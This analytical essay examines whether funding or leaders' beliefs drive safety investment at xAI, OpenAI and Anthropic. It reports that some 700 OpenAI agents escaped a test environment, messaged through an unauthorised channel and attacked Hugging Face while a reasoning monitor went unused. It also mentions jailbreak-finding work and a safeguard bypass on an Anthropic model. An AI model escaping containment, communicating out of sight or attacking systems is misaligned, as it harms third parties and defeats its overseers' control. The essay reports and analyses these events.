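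Two anonymous former employees gave The Verge a different account. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other, quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, said that there was no safety work on either the chatbot or the image model, and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". At least one of them had left before the February departures, so the two may be describing different times. By then, users had made more than a million sexualised images with Grok, including deepfakes of real women and children, according to *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*. xAI later blocked such images.

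Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, reported that he gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples of companies without a large, independent safety department.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, blames Ba rather than Musk. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that Ba had fired him the previous September, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. Kim told New York City Council in October that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX official told the hearing that she didn't know about the firing, according to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026). Kim, now president of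 the Center for AI Safety, is seeking damages, and no court has ruled on his allegations.

If Ba had been the main obstacle, safety work should have recovered after he left. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June, nearly four months later, and still found no sign of a meaningful safety team. Its reviewers also noted that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research, which several other labs test for. Four months is a short time to rebuild a team, but Musk could have announced a new one in that time.

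The changes reported since then are mostly in what Musk says. In July he proposed that leading labs give each other a week or two of access to new models before release, and he repeated the proposal in September. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reported his explanation that companies shouldn't mark their own homework. He also endorsed Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, then clarified that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan.

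### Does Musk mean his warnings?

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, offered the simplest explanation at the trial in April 2026, implying that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The judge made a related point when she told Musk's lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described (Fortune, 2026).

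The dates fit Savitt's suggestion fairly well. Musk gave a frightening account of AI while he was suing OpenAI in April and a cheerful one in July, weeks after selling SpaceX shares to the public. By September he was alarmed again, and mocked Anthropic and OpenAI for warning of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* said that his July optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". But three statements are little evidence, and the September one also followed a wave of warnings from inside the other labs.

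In 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and he was the main funder of OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He would have had little reason to do either if he thought the danger was only useful for publicity, so he probably believed in it then. It is unclear whether that belief changed once he had his own lab to run.

### Does he count something else as safety?

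Musk says Grok's looser guardrails make it a "maximally truth-seeking AI" (Fortune, 2025). On this view, training a model to refuse awkward questions is a step toward teaching it to hide or distort the truth, which would make it dangerous. In July 2026, he said it would be vanity to think he could control an AI far cleverer than himself, so what matters is giving it values that make it care about people.

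Those opinions would explain why Grok has few content limits, but not why xAI does so little research on other safety problems, because checking whether a model is honest or really cares about people is difficult technical work. Many alignment researchers at other labs do this work. A lab that shared Musk's view could cut its content moderation to almost nothing and still have a large team studying deception.

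xAI has not been careful about truth-seeking either. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company removed it, and Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer there, said that Musk had played no part. xAI publishes Grok's instructions, which is how users found the line, and that openness deserves some credit. But someone at xAI had been able to add the line without anyone else there stopping it.

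### Is winning the safety measure?

Musk founded xAI as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI. If he thinks that whoever builds the strongest AI will determine how AI turns out, and trusts himself more than Sam Altman or Google, he would expect a better Grok to reduce the risk and a safety team that slows training to increase it. He still seems to hold part of this view. In August 2026 he explained why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, couldn't follow his reasoning.

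Musk's other decisions and statements in 2026 fit this explanation poorly. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which helps the companies he would need to beat. He proposed showing unreleased models to competitors, and told The Economist, without seeming very alarmed, that there was a "good chance" Chinese companies would lead at some point. He also said that founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google had unintentionally accelerated AI, which should make him doubt that another attempt to win the race safely would work.

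By July 2026 Musk sounded more resigned. "You can just sort of be sad about it or join the club," he told Minton Beddoes.

### Was xAI too stretched to afford safety work?

A company trying to catch up has little time to spare, and xAI started years behind its competitors. A source told The Verge that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase". Fortune (2025) concluded that Musk had put speed before safety in his eagerness to overtake OpenAI.

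xAI's funding changed three times while Musk stayed in charge, which gives a rough check.

| Period | Who paid for xAI | Safety record |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to March 2025 | Private investors | One outside safety adviser; Grok 3 had fewer guardrails than some competitors |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Private investors, after a merger with X | No safety report when Grok 4 launched; Kim alleges that Ba fired him over safety |
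| February to June 2026 | SpaceX, while still private | Ba left; reviewers found no meaningful safety team |
| Since June 2026 | SpaceX, as a listed company | Musk proposed that competitors test each other's models |

Safety work didn't visibly grow after any of these changes. But the reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June, days before SpaceX's listing, so we can't tell from their grade whether stock market money made a difference. Cuts would also be hard to detect if xAI was already doing very little safety work.

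The lack of an increase is still informative. The merger gave xAI a parent, SpaceX, that had computing capacity to rent out but was losing money, and xAI was trying to catch up in every period. Neither its leader nor the pressure to move fast changed, so comparing periods with different funding can't separate their effects.

A lack of spare money and staff could explain why xAI has no large safety research programme, but not why it skips safety work that needs little of either. Writing a model card before a launch takes a few people a few weeks. Answering the Institute's survey takes less, and xAI returned it in earlier rounds, before it had SpaceX behind it. Joining the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats, would cost very little, but xAI isn't a member (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models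 should face peer review from rival labs*).

### What is left of the argument about beliefs?

Musk's record shows that a leader's belief in AI risk is a poor predictor of how much their lab invests in safety. If leaders' beliefs do drive that investment, the beliefs that matter must be about what would reduce the risk. On this account, Musk invests little because he thinks research inside one lab won't help much.

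Musk would have to be extremely pessimistic about safety research to justify skipping it. If the chance of extinction is 15%, the middle of his range, and a $100 million safety programme would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk, the programme would save an expected 120,000 of the eight billion people alive, at about $830 each. Believing that safety research rarely works would therefore not be enough. He would have to think that xAI's own research would be close to worthless, or that it would do harm by slowing the company down.

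Inferring Musk's beliefs about safety work from xAI's small safety effort would be circular, so evidence from before xAI existed is a fairer test. That evidence is mixed. Musk's $10 million gift suggests that he thought technical research was useful, in which case his lab would be expected to do some. His habits at Tesla and SpaceX suggest instead that xAI would have no big safety department but that its engineers would test thoroughly. xAI had no such department, but former staff allege that engineers released changes immediately and sometimes skipped the usual tests.

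The resigned attitude Musk expressed in 2026 fits xAI's record much better. But that was three years after he founded the company, so it could be a result of his earlier choices. A mixture of explanations seems most likely: he believes in the danger, has little faith in safety teams, and was in too much of a hurry to question his own optimism or his company's shortcuts. This is a judgement about his private thoughts and could easily be wrong.

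The explanation based on Musk's beliefs about what reduces the danger can still be tested if it makes its predictions in advance. Musk has said publicly that he thinks review by competitors would work and that it should start "immediately". xAI could offer competitors a review of its next Grok model without a law or a promise from another lab. If it keeps releasing models without making that offer, then even a leader's stated belief in a specific, cheap safeguard doesn't predict what his lab does.

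## What happened to safety work at OpenAI as its funding changed?

OpenAI is a better test than xAI of how funding affects safety work, because it had a real safety programme that could be cut and its funding changed more. It started on donations in 2015, and by 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman has been chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023.

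OpenAI's safety work has been much less steady than Altman's stated view of the danger, which has barely changed in that time. In February 2015, before he had a lab to finance, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

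### From donations to a planned stock market listing

| Date | Funding | Safety work around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Donations to a nonprofit | Early research on training models from human feedback followed |
| 2019 | Capped-profit company; $1 billion from Microsoft | Several senior safety researchers left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic |
| January 2023 | Reportedly $10 billion more from Microsoft | OpenAI opened the Superalignment and Preparedness teams later that year |
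| October 2024 | $6.6 billion, which investors could reclaim if OpenAI didn't restructure | OpenAI had closed Superalignment in May |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank and partly conditional on restructuring | OpenAI revised its safety framework in April |
| October 2025 | Recapitalisation as a public benefit corporation | OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team by February 2026 |
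| 2026 | Large private rounds; confidential filing for a share sale | OpenAI merged safety into research in July and paused some training in August |

OpenAI's founders and backers announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

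Later investors wanted OpenAI to become an ordinary company. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, and SoftBank could sharply cut its 2025 investment if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. The reported conditions concerned OpenAI's legal form, not its safety budget.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Fortune (2025) called the new company's ability to issue ordinary shares critical to raising the billions it needed, and said negotiations with Microsoft had been the main obstacle for almost a year. Microsoft received a stake worth about $135 billion. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion.

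The new structure has no cap on profits, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring. One requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. Investors therefore got the kind of company they wanted, though safety decisions kept some formal protection.

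Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by June 2026, when it filed confidentially for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

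The 20% applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise was smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team would get 20 units over four years, or five a year. If OpenAI's total use grew to 500 units a year by 2026, the team's five would be 1% of it.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never came close to getting the computing power it was promised, according to six people familiar with its work whom Kahn (2024) interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

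Nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the second interpretation, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months, but the team could no longer receive the 20%. In August 2024 Altman said that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company. OpenAI had originally promised it to the new team's effort, so he appears to have widened the definition afterwards. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

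Kahn's account is probably right in outline. Its sources were anonymous, and some may have been bitter, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions.

New money can't explain why OpenAI promised the chips in July and was refusing them within months. OpenAI made the pledge six months after Microsoft's large investment, closed the team five months before the next big round, and raised no comparable sum in between. The prospect of the next round might explain the change, as might ChatGPT, whose popularity was using up chips that researchers wanted.

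### Who could overrule Altman?

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

OpenAI reinstated Altman five days after the board removed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Sutskever had said he deeply regretted his part in the removal. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board.

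Much of the staff's and Microsoft's leverage came from money. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Microsoft supplied the computing power and could have continued the work by hiring OpenAI's employees. But many employees probably just wanted Altman back or distrusted a board that explained itself so badly.

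The evidence doesn't fully support the common account of the crisis as safety losing to profit. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said it hadn't removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The episode does show that directors with full formal control couldn't uphold a dismissal that the staff and the main funder opposed. Altman presumably faced fewer constraints afterwards, so OpenAI's later safety budgets are better evidence of what he wanted than its earlier ones.

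Five of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's shortage of chips got worse after the crisis, while one said that the shortage had existed from the start. An existing shortage could have worsened because Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources described him as the only member with enough influence to win an argument over chips.

Ilya Sutskever formally left in May 2024. Jan Leike resigned days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people remaining on their Superalignment team. By August, at least eight other researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

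### How OpenAI explains its reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly moved safety staff into larger research groups. When Leike left, Altman and Brockman said they wanted more testing of the models OpenAI was building and less theoretical work on future ones, with "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

It is reasonable to have safety researchers work alongside the people training a model, because they can find faults earlier, and a separate team can end up writing papers that nobody uses. But one manager then answers for both the model's progress and its safety, and no senior person has the sole job of asking for chips for safety work. Sutskever's absence seems to have hurt Superalignment in the same way.

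In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team. Murati and McGrew, who had been involved in refusing Superalignment's requests, announced their departures on the same day. OpenAI kept breaking up teams after they left, so the pattern didn't depend on those two executives. In October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI.

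Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the Mission Alignment team's seven members elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote the company's mission, so closing it was a much smaller loss to safety research than closing Superalignment, though Gizmodo treated it as Superalignment's successor.

The changes went further in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second merger of safety into research in less than two years. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the change to the continuing demands on safety.

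Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI still has its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and described the move as streamlining before the share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the interim head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts agree on most of the arrangement but differ on whether specialists who report to the same person still make up a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

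The departures are harder to explain as reorganization. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and a former leader of safety teams, Sandhini Agarwal, alongside Heidecke and Achiam. People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, including new wealth, but losing so many senior safety staff in a few months must have left OpenAI with less safety experience.

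### After the agents broke out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had been exchanging messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had already linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but hadn't run it on these evaluations. It had already paid to develop this system, so a lack of research money can't explain why nobody switched it on.

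OpenAI then spent heavily on safety. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and it put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also added the new monitoring with the 20% overhead. Constantin reported that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers. The 20% applies only to the work being monitored, so if the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add 5% to the total. In November OpenAI also let four outside organisations work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

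OpenAI had the same chief executive and much the same investors in June and August, and was preparing for a share sale in both months, so neither a new leader nor a new source of money caused the increase. The leaders may have changed their minds about the danger, which would support the argument that beliefs drive investment in safety. But they also had a strong commercial reason to act, because another break-in could derail the share sale. A second alarm on 7 August makes the cause harder to identify. An unreleased model, Astra, did so well on internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

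The framework didn't specify what safeguards a critical model needed. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain criticises the company for improvising them instead. The group also points out that the separate framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law omits the company's promise to stop developing critical models. Breaking the legal version can bring penalties, so OpenAI left its most demanding promise in the document that is harder to enforce, though lawyers at any company might have done the same.

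Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's safety bodies have real authority. Zico Kolter chairs the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt releases. He testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, had caused others by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. The dates and lengths of those delays aren't public, and a two-day delay would be much weaker evidence of authority than a two-month one.

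Little of the OpenAI Foundation's spending counts as the lab's safety investment. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified that the nonprofit makes grants and that the company does the AI research and "ensures safety". OpenAI announced in 2025 that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of its nearly $200 billion stake in the company.

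### Did investors squeeze safety work?

The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI's need for capital shaped nearly everything around the safety teams. The company changed its legal structure to meet investors' conditions. It had to show growth to justify each new valuation, and that growth came from ChatGPT. In December 2025, soon after the recapitalisation made fundraising easier, Altman sent a "code red" memo calling for improvements to ChatGPT. According to TechBriefly's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting, OpenAI refused or cut requests for resources from researchers working on other things. The groups behind its image and video models were also short of resources. Chen told the Financial Times that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research.

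If pressure to ship products left both video research and safety research short of resources, neither shortage has to be explained by hostility to safety. Raising more money didn't give OpenAI resources to spare, because it was raising the money to compete and already had uses for it.

OpenAI's mission statement changed as well. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had dropped the word "safely". The same revision removed a phrase about being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors, according to The Fletcher School. These changes fit the view that funding shaped OpenAI's approach to safety. However, the shorter wording closely matches a sentence that OpenAI had used in its charter since 2018, and a mission statement in a tax filing doesn't show how much the company spends on safety.

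There is no sign that any investor asked for less safety work. But investors may never need to ask, because a chief executive who knows that the next funding round depends on the next product can decide to refuse safety teams' requests for chips without being told.

### Or did the leaders want something else?

Executives refused Superalignment's requests, though OpenAI could have met them without giving up much. In the invented example above, five units a year out of a fast-growing total would not have decided whether OpenAI stayed ahead. Altman and Brockman also said publicly that they preferred testing current models to theoretical work on future ones. Someone with that preference would have cut Superalignment even with unlimited funds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, blamed OpenAI's leaders and not its investors, saying he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

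This reading doesn't easily explain the pledge, since Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made it and when OpenAI failed to deliver, and his fear of superintelligence probably didn't collapse in the months between. A more likely explanation is that the pledge reflected Sutskever's beliefs more than Altman's, and lost its support when Sutskever lost his influence. "Leaders' beliefs" would then mean the beliefs of whoever can win an internal argument, and that person can change while the chief executive stays.

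The leaders' priorities seem to explain Superalignment's closure better than funding does, because no new funding arrived between the promise and the refusals, and OpenAI could have provided the promised share. Funding explains more of what has happened since late 2024, when investors' conditions and the coming listing shaped the company's structure and gave it more to lose from any delay. Funding probably also strengthened the priorities that Altman already had. A leader more attached to long-term safety research might have protected it under the same investors, but might have raised less money.

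### Evidence that could settle it

OpenAI must already have much of the evidence, because it reviews its computing budgets every quarter. Dated figures from early 2023 onwards would show when safety's share of computing fell and whether it fell before or after each funding round. The figures would need to include what the safety teams requested as well as what they received, since a small budget may only reflect small requests. They would also need a single definition of safety, because otherwise moving a safety team into research could look like a cut or an increase even if its work and budget stayed the same.

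| Evidence | If funding squeezed safety work | If leaders' priorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of computing | Falls while OpenAI is negotiating rounds or rushing out products to support them | Falls when a senior sponsor such as Sutskever loses influence |
| Other long-term research | Suffers cuts about as deep as safety's | Keeps its chips better than safety does |
| Reasons for refusing requests | Revenue targets, investors' deadlines or customers' demand | Doubts about whether the research is useful |
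| A quarter with spare capacity | Safety gets some of it | Safety still gets little |

The share sale could make some of this public. The filing would list OpenAI's obligations to investors and suppliers, though it would be unlikely to break down research computing by team. The agreements with the attorneys general also require OpenAI to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, with the first due around October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked for that report to describe when the safety committee had delayed models and what staff and money the committee had. It did not ask for the quarterly computing figures, which would better distinguish the two explanations.

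## Has Anthropic's safety investment held up as outside capital grew?

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and still run it. Its leaders have the strongest and best-documented beliefs about AI risk of any major lab's leaders. The company has since raised more than a thousand times as much as it did in its first large funding round. If outside money weakens safety work regardless of what leaders believe, the effect should be visible at Anthropic.

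Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was worried about AI safety before he had a lab to finance. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Nolan reported that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Musk has given similar odds, but Amodei is much more confident that a lab's own safety work can change them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small.

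Amodei's beliefs also give him a reason to raise money. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading lab shows that a safeguard is practical and competitors who want the same staff and customers copy it. He thinks this works best when the lab is in the lead, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Staying in the lead costs billions, so on this view raising capital is part of the safety plan. The weakness of this reasoning is that it can excuse almost any commercial decision.

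### From $124 million to $141 billion

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large round, of $124 million, in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers now rank Anthropic first. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, reports that the company had raised $126.8 billion by June 2026. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) gives its valuation in the last private round as $965 billion. Mowshowitz put the total raised by the October filing at $141 billion, and Tallinn's round was less than a thousandth of that.

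Anthropic still had $131 billion of that, so customers have paid for most of what it has done. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026), and slightly more than that in the third quarter alone, by Mowshowitz's figures.

Fried (2026) explained in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many customers pay by usage and can leave, while Anthropic owes minimum payments for computing power for years. If the $70.7 billion due within a year were spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $8 billion during a six-week delay to a new model, whether or not customers kept spending.

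Fried also reported that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. They could hurt the company badly without any voting power. In June 2026 one of them seems to have pushed towards caution about a model Anthropic was already selling. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, noted that Amazon appeared to have reported the problem. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and argued that the flaw was narrow.

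### Safety work that continued

The best evidence would be the share of staff and computing power Anthropic gave to safety each year since 2021. Anthropic has published the computing share for only one week, the 6% figure for July 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the share has risen or fallen. Finke's count of publications covers several years and showed a falling safety share, but it was incomplete.

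Publishing the 6% figure is mild evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because a single-digit figure is unflattering to a company known for safety and Anthropic released it weeks before asking the public to buy its stock. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, which Amodei had promised to do without waiting for competitors.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one example of continuing safety work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goal covered the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' results from April to September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose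 the goal and judged the result, but building the system still required spending on safety.

Holding back a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, only a few organisations that protect against cyberattacks had access. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. Cynics saw the warnings about Mythos as marketing, since the company was selling a version with guardrails two months after announcing it. Thompson has some sympathy with the cynics but still thought the cautious release was justified.

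On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training on its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Stock market investors evidently didn't prevent any of this. But OpenAI, which has different leaders and funding, announced a similar delay within hours. Something the two labs share, such as alarming results from their newest models, may therefore explain the timing better than Amodei's convictions do.

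### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic won a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, which made Claude the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the company kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

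The contract made up a little over 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, but the wider damage could be much larger. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

This is the clearest case of Anthropic's leaders accepting a commercial loss for a principle. It is weaker evidence about safety investment because it concerns who may use a model and for what. A leader could refuse to build autonomous weapons and still spend nothing on research into loss of control. The refusal may also have benefited Anthropic. Claude went to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Axios reporting summarised in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

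### The end of the pause pledge

Also in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had introduced in 2023. Techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how version 3.0 dropped the company's pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready and replaced it with roadmaps, public goals that Anthropic grades itself against. Co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He called the change a renewed commitment to safety.

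Kaplan argues that one lab's pause wouldn't make the world safer. Suppose Anthropic stops for six months while two competitors are three months behind. They reach its level after three months and lead by three months when it starts again. The dangerous ability has still arrived, possibly at a less careful company, and Anthropic has lost the influence that came with being first. But the ability arrived three months later than it otherwise would have, which has some value, so the argument shows that a lone pause helps only a little.

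In June Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the whole industry, saying that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other (Quartz, 2026). Checking would be hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

Supporters of flexible policies also argue that a policy can be useful without binding anyone. If several labs adopt a safeguard voluntarily, legislators can see that it works and make it compulsory. That is a reasonable case for publishing safety goals, but it doesn't require dropping a promise that competitors might have copied.

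Within about a month, the same leaders with the same investors dropped their pause pledge, refused the Pentagon and began holding back their best model. Neither a loss of conviction nor pressure from investors explains all three decisions. The leaders gave up a rule that could have overridden their judgement, but kept the freedom to be careful case by case. Amodei's position in November was that Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is also a promise to pause, but only the leaders' own opinion can trigger it. Anthropic's caution therefore depends more on its leaders' beliefs than it did under the old policy.

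The rewrite still weakened Anthropic's safety investment, because that investment includes decision authority, and safety staff can cite a written rule in an argument. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, also objected to a separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law and that has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary flexibility.

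Anthropic may be restoring part of what it removed. In October it said rules against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research, and it plans a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its six-week delay could end on 11 January, four days before the framework is due.

### What Anthropic told investors

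Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and its mission of responsible AI development. It also treated its safety reputation as a business risk, warning that its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. He also thought its disclosures as a public benefit corporation described effort more than results. Companies use securities filings to disclose risks to investors, so the filing's focus was predictable. That explanation doesn't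 apply to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), whose first goal is to solve the technical problems of AI safety.

Mowshowitz complained that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and the delay Anthropic announced a month later suggests that he was right. If so, the funding is affecting what the company says more than what it does, at least for now. But people who bought shares after reading the filing may feel misled if the sacrifices grow, and they could sell or sue.

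His other objection is to Anthropic's plan for keeping up with competitors. By his reading, the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails. In November Amodei asked for laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to every lab. But no such laws exist yet, and Anthropic has told its shareholders that it will pursue the process its chief executive wants governments to restrain.

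Other critics doubt Amodei himself more than his company's documents. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei called for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2026), argued that anyone who builds superintelligence because others will do it anyway has a duty to do everything possible to change that situation, and that Anthropic's leaders don't. By this argument, a lab that believed it had a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity would act far more drastically than Anthropic does. Amodei could answer that the odds depend on who builds the technology, but it would still be disputed whether a careful leader lowers them.

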